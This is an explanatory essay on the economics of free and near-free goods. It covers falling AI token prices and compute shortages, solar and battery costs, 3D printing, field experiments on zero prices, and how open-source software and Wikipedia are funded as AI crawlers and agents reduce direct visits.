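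The average price per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, from a peak of $1.15 to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Elsewhere Ramp gives an average of $0.72 for April, so either most of the drop came within weeks of the peak or the two figures measure slightly different things. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that sellers cut their prices and customers also switched to cheaper models. OpenAI reduced the price of one small model by 80 percent, and some companies began steering employees away from the most expensive models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent to 45 percent within about a month, whereas in 2025 buyers had moved toward more expensive models.

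Spending may have started to fall too. Among the 1 percent of firms that spend the most per employee, the monthly figure fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. One month is far too little to establish a trend, and Ramp warns that this group is small and that many engineers take August off. If the decline continues, AI would begin to meet Song's condition for abundance, which requires a shrinking share of society's resources as well as a low price.

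### Flat fees, usage limits and scarce chips

A price can also be low because somebody else is paying. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could provide usage that would cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's metered prices. OpenAI's own costs are lower, because metered prices include a profit margin and few subscribers use their full allowance. Epoch AI guesses that the margin is about half, in which case a subscriber who used the full allowance would still cost OpenAI about $7,000, or 35 times the fee. Light users, business customers or investors have to make up the difference, and subscription prices don't show which.

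Tangermann (2026) argues in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that customers have long paid less than AI's true cost. Some of that cost is fixed, such as training a model or building a data centre. A company can earn a margin on every token and still lose money overall, so losses alone don't prove that it sells tokens below marginal cost. But flat fees for unlimited use can push the price per token below marginal cost when customers hand work to software agents that run all night.

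Companies have responded by rationing. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, and made them pay by the token instead. At the start of November, TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* reported that Musk had cut subscribers' allowances because serving them cost too much relative to revenue. *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) links OpenAI's new price plans to a shortage of computing power.

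Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the shortage by calculating how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. It estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about 10-fold. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth in use comes from small models that need far less computing. At the end of 2025, the chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mainly on how much text each request contained, while demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

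The article, published in May, predicted that a shortage would push up the price of the largest models and that customers who didn't pay the higher price would move to smaller ones. At the time, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.5, cost $30 per million output tokens. By November its flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison lists at $40, down from $50 for the version before it. Google had also scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December. These increases fit the prediction, but the newer models are also more capable than those of May, so scarce chips may not be the only reason for the higher prices. Chip supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

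### Learning rates and solar panels

Solar panels have a much longer record than AI. Researchers summarise it with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a product falls each time the total quantity ever made doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in aeroplane factories in 1936. As a formula,

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

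To find *b*, researchers plot the logarithm of price against the logarithm of cumulative output and measure how steeply the line slopes down. According to Our World in Data, a research website based at Oxford, a solar panel cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Over that period, total installed capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 580,000, which is almost 21 doublings. Those two endpoints imply that each doubling cut the price by 24 percent, while a line fitted through all the years gives about 20 percent. At 20 percent, three more doublings would roughly halve the price again.

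The line doesn't prove that making more panels made them cheap. Cheaper panels also sell better, and both output and general technical knowledge grew steadily over the period. A 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues found that a rule based only on time predicted costs almost as well as Wright's rule.

Most of these studies also use prices rather than costs, because manufacturers keep their costs secret. In the mid-2000s, a shortage of purified silicon kept panel prices high for several years. In 2024, panels sold for around 10 cents a watt because Chinese factories had built far more capacity than the world needed, and several of the largest manufacturers reported heavy losses. Part of that low price came at shareholders' expense, and prices could rise again if factories close.

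### Power at noon and power on demand

A solar farm has almost no marginal cost once it is built, so the cost of its electricity depends almost entirely on the fixed cost. The usual measure, the levelised cost, spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large solar farms at $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024, or 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure doesn't include the cost of supplying electricity when the sun isn't shining.

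Batteries can move some of it to the evening. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that battery packs for fixed storage cost about $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025. A working installation costs more because it also needs land, wiring, control equipment and a grid connection. The energy think tank Ember estimated an all-in cost of about $125 per kilowatt-hour for projects outside China and the United States, which adds roughly $65 to each megawatt-hour that passes through the battery. If half of a solar farm's output goes through storage, the average cost becomes

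$43 + 0.5 × $65 = $75.50 per megawatt-hour

That covers an ordinary night, but a week of cloud or a dark northern winter is harder to cover. In an earlier study, Ember calculated that solar panels and batteries could supply steady power for 97 percent of the hours in a year in Las Vegas at $104 per megawatt-hour. A similar installation in Birmingham, England, would do so for 62 percent of the hours. Other power stations must supply the rest, and they cost money to keep ready even if they seldom run.

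American households paid an average of about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, nearly four times the world average cost of new solar generation. Much of the difference pays for wires, maintenance and backup, and cheaper panels do little to reduce those costs.

Wholesale electricity prices vary greatly by hour. In Germany, the price for next-day delivery fell below zero in 301 hours of 2023, 457 hours of 2024 and 573 hours of 2025, which was about 6.5 percent of the hours in 2025. Yet the average price rose from about €79 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to about €89 in 2025. More midday hours with prices below zero didn't bring the average down, because gas plants still often set the price in the evening.

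A price below zero does not mean that electricity costs less than nothing to make. Some power stations are expensive to stop and restart, so their owners will pay to keep them running for a few hours. Many older German solar and wind plants receive a guaranteed payment for each unit they feed in, so their owners have no reason to switch off when nobody wants the power. This subsidy helps push prices below zero. Solar farms also lower the price of their own power because they all generate at once. In 2024, German solar power sold for an average of about €46 per megawatt-hour, compared with just under €80 for electricity overall.

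### The cost of a printed part

Additive manufacturing builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. The file costs almost nothing to copy, but each object still needs material, machine time and labour. A plastic bracket from a small workshop might cost:

| Component | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 50 grams of plastic at $20 a kilogram | $1.00 |
| Machine time | 4 hours at 50 cents, including power, repairs and failed prints | $2.00 |
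| Labour | 4 minutes at $30 an hour to start the job, remove the part and clean it | $2.00 |
| Total | | $5.00 |

A factory would normally make the same bracket by injecting hot plastic into a metal mould. Suppose the mould costs $10,000 and each part then costs 50 cents. For *n* parts, moulding is cheaper when

10,000 + 0.50*n* < 5.00*n*

which happens beyond about 2,200 parts. At 100,000 parts, the moulded bracket costs 60 cents and the printed one still costs $5. Even free plastic would only raise the break-even point to about 2,900.

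3D printing thus removes most of the fixed cost but leaves a higher marginal cost than the factory had, which is almost the reverse of what zero-marginal-cost forecasts describe. So it works very well for things people need in small numbers or in unique shapes. Printers make most of the world's hearing-aid shells, and Align Technology prints an individual mould for each of the roughly one million clear dental aligners it makes a day. But the consultancy Wohlers Associates put the whole industry's revenue at about $15 billion in 2024, around a tenth of 1 percent of the value that manufacturing adds worldwide.

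Studies that find large savings from 3D printing at home tend to compare prices that cover different things. In 2013, Wittbrodt and colleagues priced 20 household items, such as shower heads and phone cases, and found that a family could print them for about $18 instead of paying between $312 and $1,944 online. The $18 covers plastic and electricity but not the family's time, while the shop prices also include design, packaging, delivery and the retailer's margin.

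### The printer that copies itself

Machine time might become nearly free if a printer could print another printer. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath to build such a machine, and he set out the idea in a 2004 essay, *Wealth Without Money*. Anyone who owned one could make another for a friend, the friend could do the same, and the number of machines would grow exponentially without factories.

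In May 2008 a RepRap 3D printer printed the plastic parts for another RepRap. Bowyer's team estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the machines within two and a half years of the design's first release. But the printer could make only around half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Builders still had to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, and put everything together by hand. The parts for a RepRap cost several hundred dollars, while commercial printers of the time cost tens of thousands.

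Home 3D printers are now cheaper still, and good ones sell for $200 to $300. The market-research firm CONTEXT counted more than a million entry-level machines shipped in the first quarter of 2025. RepRap's free designs for a self-copying printer helped make these machines cheap, as did the expiry of an important patent in 2009. But most of them are mass-produced in Chinese factories from moulded parts, because a company that sells hundreds of thousands of printers sells far more than it needs to justify the cost of the moulds.

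### What a robot costs per hour

Robots could remove the $2 of labour from the bracket's cost, and eventually much of the labour that goes into making the motors and circuit boards. Robot prices have fallen quickly. The Chinese company Unitree launched a small humanoid robot at $16,000 in 2024 and a simpler one at $5,900 in 2025. Later that year, the company 1X offered its household robot, NEO, for $20,000.

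The cost per task of a robot's work depends on its speed, its lifespan and how often a person has to step in, as well as its purchase price. Makers publish prices but rarely publish the other figures. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts three years and works 2,000 hours a year. It costs about $3.30 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it works at a quarter of a person's speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs about $13, and paying someone to rescue it twice a day adds to that. When 1X announced NEO, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, so people would still do part of the work.

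### Housing, care and education

Goods that have become cheap are a limited part of what households buy. Between 2000 and 2022, overall American consumer prices rose by about three-quarters and average hourly wages roughly doubled. In official price series that the economist Mark Perry has charted, hospital services roughly tripled in price, college tuition rose nearly as much, and childcare more than doubled, while television prices fell by 97 percent. Baumol's cost disease predicts such a gap between services and manufactured goods, although American hospital prices also reflect weak competition.

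The price records for televisions and medical care both depend on how statisticians adjust for quality. The official index for televisions falls so far because it counts a larger and sharper screen as a price cut, not because a set that cost $1,000 in 2000 now sells for $30. Quality is harder to adjust for in medical care. In 1998, the economist David Cutler and colleagues studied heart-attack treatment, whose price had been rising steadily by the usual measures. Once they counted the value of the extra months that patients lived, the cost of treatment had fallen by about 1 percent a year after inflation. Bills had risen because hospitals were doing more, and some of the additional treatment was effective.

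Subsidies make it harder to infer the cost of education from its price. In 2024–25, American public universities listed average tuition of $11,610 for in-state students. The College Board estimates that first-time full-time students among them paid about $2,480 after grants, well below the 2012–13 peak in real terms. The price fell because taxpayers and donors paid a larger share of the cost of teaching, which had not fallen.

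The price of a house covers both the building and the land under it. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Knoll, Schularick and Steger traced house prices in 14 rich countries back to 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices changed little until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly. Rising land prices account for about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War, and construction costs for most of the rest. Suppose a house sells for $500,000, of which $300,000 is for the land. Robots that halved the construction cost would lower the price to $400,000, as long as buyers didn't use the savings to bid up the land.

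## What experiments with zero prices found

In the firewood example, households used a little more wood each time its price fell, with no extra jump when the price reached zero. If people behave like this, a charge of a few cents does almost no harm, and a free good is only slightly more popular than a very cheap one. Researchers have tested this with chocolates, visits to the doctor, mosquito nets and bus passes. They found that people often treat zero differently from a very low price, but don't always take more when something is free.

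### Chocolates for one cent and for nothing

The best-known test is *Zero as a Special Price* (2007) by Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely. They offered about 400 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a choice between a Lindt truffle and a Hershey's Kiss, a much plainer chocolate, with a limit of one per person. When the truffle cost 15 cents and the Kiss one cent, 36 percent bought the truffle and 14 percent the Kiss. When the truffle cost 14 cents and the Kiss was free, 19 percent bought the truffle and 42 percent took the Kiss.

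Both prices fell by one cent, so the truffle still cost 14 cents more than the Kiss. Suppose someone values the truffle at 40 cents and the Kiss at 10. Before the cut, the truffle leaves them 25 cents better off and the Kiss 9 cents. After it, the gains are 26 and 10 cents. The truffle's gain is 16 cents larger both times, so this person has no reason to switch. The price cut might attract people who would otherwise have bought nothing, but it can't explain why truffle sales fell by almost half.

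Shampanier and her colleagues repeated the test in a cafeteria to check whether people chose the free chocolate because it saved them the trouble of finding a coin. Customers there were already paying for their lunch, and the chocolate went on the same bill. The free Kiss was still disproportionately popular. The researchers concluded that people get extra pleasure from a free offer. In another test, the effect faded when people had to compare the two options carefully before choosing.

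Later researchers have mostly tested the zero-price effect on other goods rather than repeat the original experiment. Fan, Cai and Bodenhausen (2022), in *The boomerang effect of zero pricing*, list studies that found a stronger effect for treats than for useful products, and a weaker one for expensive goods. Ching, Granlund and Sundström (2019), in *Quantifying the Zero-Price Effect in the Field*, found the effect among Swedish patients choosing between equivalent medicines, but a study of insurance premiums in Colorado did not find it. The variety of settings is reassuring, since a single published result in this area is weak evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and only about half held up.

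### When people can take ten

Experiments that limit each person to one chocolate can't show how much people would take without the limit. For *The Role of Social Norms in Zero Price effects* (2023), Zhang, Lane and Grisolia ran a stall in a café and a shopping mall in Ningbo, China, and let people take up to ten items. They recorded 1,393 people who noticed the offer, none of whom knew it was an experiment. Some were offered the items for free, and others for one cent each. A third group had to pay by phone but got the money back immediately, so getting the items was as much trouble for them as for the second group.

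| Chocolate | Price | People who took any | Average per taker | Total per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap brand | One cent | 21% | 6.7 | 139 |
| Cheap brand | Free | 43% | 2.0 | 85 |
| Cheap brand | One cent, refunded | 41% | 7.4 | 302 |
| Godiva | One cent | 44% | 9.1 | 403 |
| Godiva | Free | 53% | 2.1 | 110 |
| Godiva | One cent, refunded | 28% | 5.6 | 158 |

More people took chocolates when they were free, but most took only one or two, while those who paid a cent often took all ten. The stall therefore gave away fewer chocolates than it sold at one cent, although the difference was statistically significant only for Godiva. Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy and Ernan Haruvy had found the same pattern in 2018.

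Both teams think manners explain this. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how acceptable it would be to take different amounts. Participants rated taking ten free items as much less acceptable than buying ten for a cent each. But the refunds complicate this explanation. Refunded chocolates were free too, yet people who chose the cheap ones took more than seven on average. Perhaps scanning a payment code made the exchange feel like a purchase, or perhaps only people who wanted a lot of chocolate bothered to scan.

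In either case, people held back when taking a gift from someone sitting in front of them. Someone who downloads files or asks a machine for parts has no host to offend, so a free system that relies on manners may work better in person than through an anonymous app.

### Free things that take time

A free offer can also make people think harder about its drawbacks, such as the time it takes. Fan and colleagues asked 205 American students how much they wanted to attend a trial class on managing stress. On a scale from 1 to 7, interest in an online class averaged 3.5 when it was free and 2.9 when it cost $2. For a class on another campus, about 40 minutes away, free admission lowered interest from 3.1 to 2.5. Students who saw the free offer wrote more complaints about the time the class would take, whereas those who saw the $2 price seem to have thought about the money instead.

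The same pattern appeared in the records of a Chinese tutoring company that ran about 3,500 short promotional classes. Online classes filled best when they were free, while in-person classes filled best at a low price. But the company chose which classes to give away and may have chosen some because it expected them to be hard to fill. The student experiment avoided this problem, but it measured only what people said they wanted.

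### Free medical care

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment tested free medical care in six parts of the United States between 1974 and 1982. Researchers randomly assigned about 5,800 people under retirement age to insurance plans for three or five years. One plan made care free, while others made families pay 25, 50 or 95 percent of their bills up to a yearly limit. *Consumer-Directed Managed Care*, a post by the American doctors' group PNHP, quotes an article by the experiment's director, Joseph Newhouse, in which he gives that limit as $1,000 in late-1970s dollars, and less for poorer families.

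People with free care saw a doctor about 4.6 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for those who paid 95 percent of the cost. Their total medical spending was about 45 percent higher. The increase was large but limited, even though nobody restricted their visits. Dental spending jumped in the first year of free care as people caught up on treatment they had put off, and then fell back.

For the average person, the extra care produced no measurable improvement in health. Most of the exceptions were people who were both poor and ill. Free care lowered blood pressure among poor people with high blood pressure, and the researchers estimated that it cut the risk of death by about 10 percent for people at high risk. It also improved eyesight, largely because more people got glasses. Patients who had to pay gave up effective treatments about as often as ineffective ones, so charging did little to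 select for effective care.

Random assignment could not stop people from refusing a plan or leaving early, which may have biased these results. In a 2013 review, Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein calculated that 88 percent of the people offered free care joined and stayed to the end, compared with 63 percent of those offered the 95 percent plan. If people who expected large bills were more likely to refuse the costly plan, the experiment exaggerates how much free care increased spending. The three economists still found it very unlikely that price had no effect.

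The RAND plans jumped from free care to a 25 percent charge, so they can't show whether a price of zero has a special effect. Japan offers a better test because its towns charge many different amounts for children's care. Iizuka and Shigeoka (2018), in *Is Zero a Special Price?*, followed children aged 7 to 14 in 294 municipalities over ten years as local charges changed. When care was free, 44 percent of children saw a doctor in a given month. Charges of $2, $3 and $5 a visit all reduced this by a similar amount, so most of the effect came from charging anything at all. Iizuka and Shigeoka extended the trend down to a price just above zero and estimated that the smallest possible charge would reduce the number of children seeing a doctor each month by 4.8 percent.

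The $2 charge had little effect on whether sicker children saw a doctor at least once a month. In a Japanese summary of the study, Iizuka reports that frequent visits by healthier children fell by about 30 percent. Inappropriate use of antibiotics fell by 18 percent, but use of valuable services such as depression screening also fell, by 10 percent. Making care free everywhere instead of charging $2 would add about $64 a year to the cost of each child's care. *Free for Children?* (Iizuka and Shigeoka, 2019) found that this kind of extra spending did not improve children's health in the short or medium term. The towns chose their own charges, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, but visits changed abruptly when the charges did.

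### Free bed nets in Kenya

People sometimes argue that recipients waste free goods. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), using insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. They randomly assigned prenatal clinics in western Kenya to give the nets away or sell them for up to 60 cents, about a tenth of the cost of supplying one. Staff later visited women's homes to check whether the nets were hanging up.

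Women who got free mosquito nets were as likely to use them as women who had paid. Raising the price from zero to 60 cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. The women who paid were no more likely to be anaemic, a common sign of malaria, so charging for nets had not directed them to the women who needed them most.

Charging for a bed net might affect its use in two ways. The price might select people who already want to use the net, or paying might make people feel they should get their money's worth. To separate these effects, Cohen and Dupas gave some women a surprise discount after they had agreed to pay the posted price. These women used their nets just as much as those who paid the full price, so paying did not create a sense of commitment.

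Suppose a net costs $6 to supply and 60 percent of women who get one use it. If 100 women take free nets, the programme spends $600 and 60 nets get used, at $10 per net in use. If it charges 60 cents and only 40 women take one, it spends $216 after subtracting their payments and 24 nets get used, at $9 per net in use. The charge saves a dollar per net in use but leaves 36 more women unprotected. It also leaves their neighbours less protected, because treated nets kill mosquitoes that would have bitten them.

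Other trials had similar results. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The price is wrong* reviews ten randomised trials of charges for health and education products. In a Kenyan programme that treated children for intestinal worms, take-up fell from 75 percent to 19 percent when parents had to pay an average of 30 cents per child. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro found that households willing to pay more for water disinfectant were more likely to use it, but again paying itself had no clear effect on use. For some products, a price can therefore reduce waste by screening out people who are less likely to use them.

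Dupuit reasoned that a small toll causes very little waste, which assumes that the people it keeps away hardly value the good. That assumption fails for a parent who has almost no cash or underestimates the danger of worms. In Japan, by contrast, many of the visits that a $2 charge prevented seem to have been worth little. Whether a token charge is a good idea depends on what people give up because of it, which can't be judged from the number who stay away.

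### Free travel in Santiago

Owen Bull, Juan Carlos Muñoz and Hugo Silva gave randomly chosen workers in Santiago, Chile, a pass for two weeks of unlimited free public transport and compared their travel with that of workers who had to pay. *The impact of fare-free public transport on travel behavior* (2021) reports that the workers with passes made about 12 percent more trips in total. Most of the increase came outside rush hour, when trips rose by 23 percent. The researchers found no clear evidence that people drove less.

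The timing matters because an extra passenger on a half-empty afternoon bus costs almost nothing, while one at rush hour may force the operator to run another bus. If the same pattern held across the city, free travel would strain the system less than the rise in trips suggests. It would also do little to reduce traffic and pollution, since people mostly added trips instead of replacing car journeys.

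In a Danish experiment with about 1,000 car drivers, John Thøgersen and Berit Møller found that a free one-month pass increased the use of public transport, but four months later the recipients used it no more than the other drivers. Near Seattle, Rebecca Brough, Matthew Freedman and David Phillips gave free passes to people on low incomes. The recipients rode considerably more, but the researchers found no clear effect on employment. Cities that have abolished fares provide evidence on a larger scale, but without random assignment.

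### Things people want because others can't have them

Free access can also make a good worth less to the people who get it. Imas and Kristof Madarász offered people a product and told some of them that a random group of others would have no chance to get it. Those people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. Nobody knew who the buyers were, so they could not have been paying to impress anyone. The exclusion was random, so it carried no information about quality.

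In a second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed to them. Making a print the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-generated art by 21 percent. Imas suggests that bidders doubted an AI image could be truly exclusive, since someone could always generate another.

These results mean a price may partly measure the appeal of keeping others out. Suppose someone would pay $10 for a product that many people can't get but only $5 if everyone could have it. A seller who relied on the $10 figure would overestimate what free access is worth to each person. But the extra $5 doesn't show that exclusion is good for society, because it leaves out the people who get nothing. The finding is also little evidence about medicines or bus rides, which are useful however many people have them.

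### When free use levels off

Time explains some of the difference between a bus ride and a download. The full cost of using something is

full cost = price + (time it takes × value of that time)

Suppose a bus trip costs $1 and takes half an hour, and the passenger values their time at $5 an hour. The full cost is $3.50, and removing the fare lowers it by only 29 percent, to $2.50. If an article costs $1 and takes a second to download, removing the price removes nearly all of the cost of getting it. Reading it still takes time, but people can download far more than they will read.

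People also reach the point of needing no more of some goods sooner than others. A family needs only enough nets to cover its beds, and a cavity needs filling only once. Demand for a free good can therefore surge at first and then subside, as it did for dental care in the RAND experiment. Healthy people can find more reasons to see a doctor, but each visit takes up part of their day.

Software agents can keep requesting computing without taking up a person's time or reaching a point where they have had enough, as AI companies found when they had to restrict their flat-fee subscriptions. A person typing each request would eventually have to stop to sleep. The Chinese chocolate stall suggests that some people take less out of politeness, but politeness would not restrain an agent told to search as widely as possible. Free use is therefore most likely to level off where it takes a person's own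 time, meets a need that people can satisfy, or happens in front of others. Without any of these, the supplier may need to set a limit or a price even if each unit costs very little.

### What small trials miss

A trial with a few hundred bus passes is too small to make the buses fuller. If everyone in Santiago got one, some passengers might give up because they couldn't find a seat, and the city might run more buses, which would attract others. The RAND experiment had the same limitation because its participants were a tiny share of each doctor's patients. In 2007, Amy Finkelstein estimated that the introduction of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, increased hospital spending more than six times as much as evidence from individual patients would have predicted. She attributed the difference to hospitals having a reason to open new units and adopt expensive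 treatments when a whole market gains insurance.

Short trials can understate or overstate the long-run effect of a zero price. People don't sell their cars or move to a suburb because the train is free for two weeks, but they may hurry to use a temporary offer. In Japan, families brought forward visits to the doctor when they knew free care was about to end and delayed them when it was about to begin. Iizuka and Shigeoka excluded the months around each change to avoid counting these shifts in timing as a lasting effect.

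The appeal of a free good also depends on the prices of other goods. The Hershey's Kiss was attractive partly because the truffle beside it cost 14 cents. If both were free, anyone who liked truffles better would have no reason to take the Kiss, so demand would move towards the goods people liked best. In an economy where most goods were free, the special appeal of a free offer might disappear, and the demand for quality could become much harder to meet. People would also have more money to spend on goods that still had a price, and they might work less and so have more time to use the free ones.

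None of these experiments tested whether anyone would keep making the goods. Shampanier and her colleagues got their chocolates from companies that sold them, and the Santiago passes worked on buses that fares and taxes had already paid for.

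## What free software and free knowledge show

Open-source software and Wikipedia offer evidence on whether people will keep making things that others can take for free. Open-source programmers publish their code so that others can use and change it, and volunteers have written Wikipedia since 2001. Its founders would have been delighted with 100,000 articles. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), Wikipedia now has 68 million articles, and people viewed its pages 1.9 trillion times between 2015 and 2025.

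### Work without prices or managers

The legal scholar Benkler (2002) called this way of working peer production in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*. The title refers to Linux, a free operating system whose mascot is a penguin, and to Coase, who had explained why firms exist. Benkler's later essay *Peer Production and Cooperation* describes groups that organise themselves mainly by means other than price signals or a chain of command.

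Contributors pick their own tasks. Someone who finds a bug in a free program can write a fix and send it in as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers then accept or reject it. On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately, and anyone who disagrees can undo them.

This works only for certain projects. EdTech Books' *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* summarises the argument that a project's total cost matters less than whether people can divide it up. The work has to split into separate pieces, some small enough to do in a spare half hour, and putting them together has to be cheap. Unlike a novel, an encyclopedia fits this description well. Weak motives, such as enjoyment or the respect of other contributors, are enough to get people to do small pieces. P2P Foundation's *Coase's Penguin* adds that the product must be information or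 culture, and that many people must already own the equipment needed to make it, which is true of computers but not of chip factories.

Without prices, what gets made depends on what contributors care about. Wikipedia has detailed coverage of transport, comics and weather partly because some people have spent thousands of hours on those subjects. Its editors also argue about what to leave out. A group of road enthusiasts left and started their own site about highways after other editors deleted their articles on minor roads.

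Wikipedia's contributors can take their articles elsewhere because the text carries a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy it, even to sell, provided they credit the source and release any adapted version on the same terms. Some software licences have a similar rule, called copyleft, while others let companies put the code into closed products. Copyleft relies on copyright, because authors who could forbid copying allow it on condition that others pass on the same freedom. A copyleft licence keeps existing work free but doesn't fund further development.

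Checking quality takes more work than copying. Software projects run automated tests before a maintainer reads the code. At Distributed Proofreaders, which prepares old books for free release, several volunteers read each page. Wikipedia's volunteers run programs that detect and undo vandalism, and because they are unpaid, nobody can order them to continue. According to *Big Tech's Anti-Labor Playbook Has Come for Wikipedia*, an opinion piece from May 2026, some of them offered to switch those programs off in support of paid staff who wanted a union.

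### What open-source software is worth

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from a 2024 paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they combined a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code companies use on their websites. They calculated that rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company had to write its own version of everything it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

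The larger figure overstates what the world would lose without free software. Companies could not have paid it, because it is more than twice the roughly $3.4 trillion the world spent on all software in 2020. Many would have bought a shared product instead or done without. A paid program also saves its customers from each having to write their own, so most of the gap between the two figures reflects the benefit of sharing code, not of giving it away.

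The total also depends heavily on a few packages. Heise's *Harvard study* reports that code in the programming language Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the value to users, although rewriting it would cost only about $803 million. About 5 percent of the developers created 96 percent of the value to users. The more recent *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of roughly $1,000 of benefit for each dollar of development cost. Even if these estimates are ten times too high, the software is worth far more than it cost.

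### Who pays

Delivering Wikipedia is cheap. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, had revenue of $185.4 million in the year to June 2024, including $168.2 million in donations, according to its accounts. It spent $106.8 million on staff and only $3.1 million on internet hosting, less than half of what it spent on processing donations. At an average of about 190 billion page views a year, a dollar of hosting delivers roughly 60,000 pages, though engineers and equipment cost extra. A small minority of readers can therefore pay for everyone, and volunteers write the articles.

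Open-source software depends more on companies. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey's estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly through their employees' working time. A cloud company may pay programmers to improve Linux because its own servers run it, and it recovers the cost from the price of cloud services. Open-source software is therefore good evidence that a free good can last, but weaker evidence that it can last without a market that helps fund it.

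Companies mostly look after the free software that they need and notice. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. Thousands of companies used it, and each could hope that another would pay. In 2024, an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a back door in xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years helping the tool's overworked, unpaid maintainer and had gained the right to publish new versions. In a survey that year by the company Tidelift, 60 percent of maintainers said they were unpaid.

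### Crawlers and missing readers

AI companies copy websites with programs called crawlers, which have made Wikipedia more expensive to run. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so the Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of them on servers close to readers. Its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains that crawlers also open obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that bots account for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. On average, a bot's page view therefore creates at least three times as much of this traffic as a person's. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* adds that the bandwidth people and bots used to download images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024.

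The foundation has responded by slowing down some crawlers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), and by charging companies such as Google and Meta for faster, more convenient access to the same free text. This service, Wikimedia Enterprise, earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, about 4 percent of the foundation's revenue, up from $3.4 million the year before. *Mining the commons* argues for a levy on heavy AI use, but warns that charging becomes enclosure, the fencing-off of a shared resource, if a few parties set the terms in secret.

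Losing readers could be a larger problem, because readers become editors and donors. After the Wikimedia Foundation improved its methods for detecting bots, Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search* reported that human traffic to Wikipedia had fallen by 8 percent in a year. The foundation blames AI answers and social video. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, describes a University of Washington paper which found that one cause, the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, reduced visits from search by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure.

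The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the change a structural shift in its draft plan for 2026–27. Donors were still supporting it in June 2025, when its yearly revenue had risen to $208.6 million and its reserves could cover 17 months of spending. A shortage of editors might take longer to show than a loss of donations and be harder to fix with money.

### A model of free software with fewer visitors

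Koren and colleagues analyse a similar problem in software. In vibe coding, a person describes the program they want, and an AI agent chooses and combines free packages to build it. The person may never learn which packages the agent used, so they don't read the documentation, report bugs or hire the author. Many authors earn something from free software only through such contact, which brings them a reputation, job offers and customers.

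In the model, an author pays one cost to write a package and another to publish it and look after it. Authors do this only if they expect enough in return from users. Let *v* be the share of use that goes through AI agents. If authors gain only from people who come to them directly, then

reward per user = (1 − *v*) × reward before AI

AI also makes it easier to write new packages. With *v* at 70 percent and the paper's preferred values for everything else, the cost of writing falls by about 12 percent, but the reward falls by 70 percent. Authors would start fewer projects if the reward fell by more than about 11 percent. The paper's formulas imply that in the long run the number of published packages falls by 70 percent and users' benefit by about 36 percent, even though AI makes each package easier to use. If only developers used AI and users still came directly, users' benefit would rise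 by about 5 percent.

These results depend on authors having no other income. Koren and colleagues calculate that authors would keep starting as many projects if 84 percent of their reward came from sources that don't depend on visits, such as company funding. They think most of the open-source world falls well short of that share.

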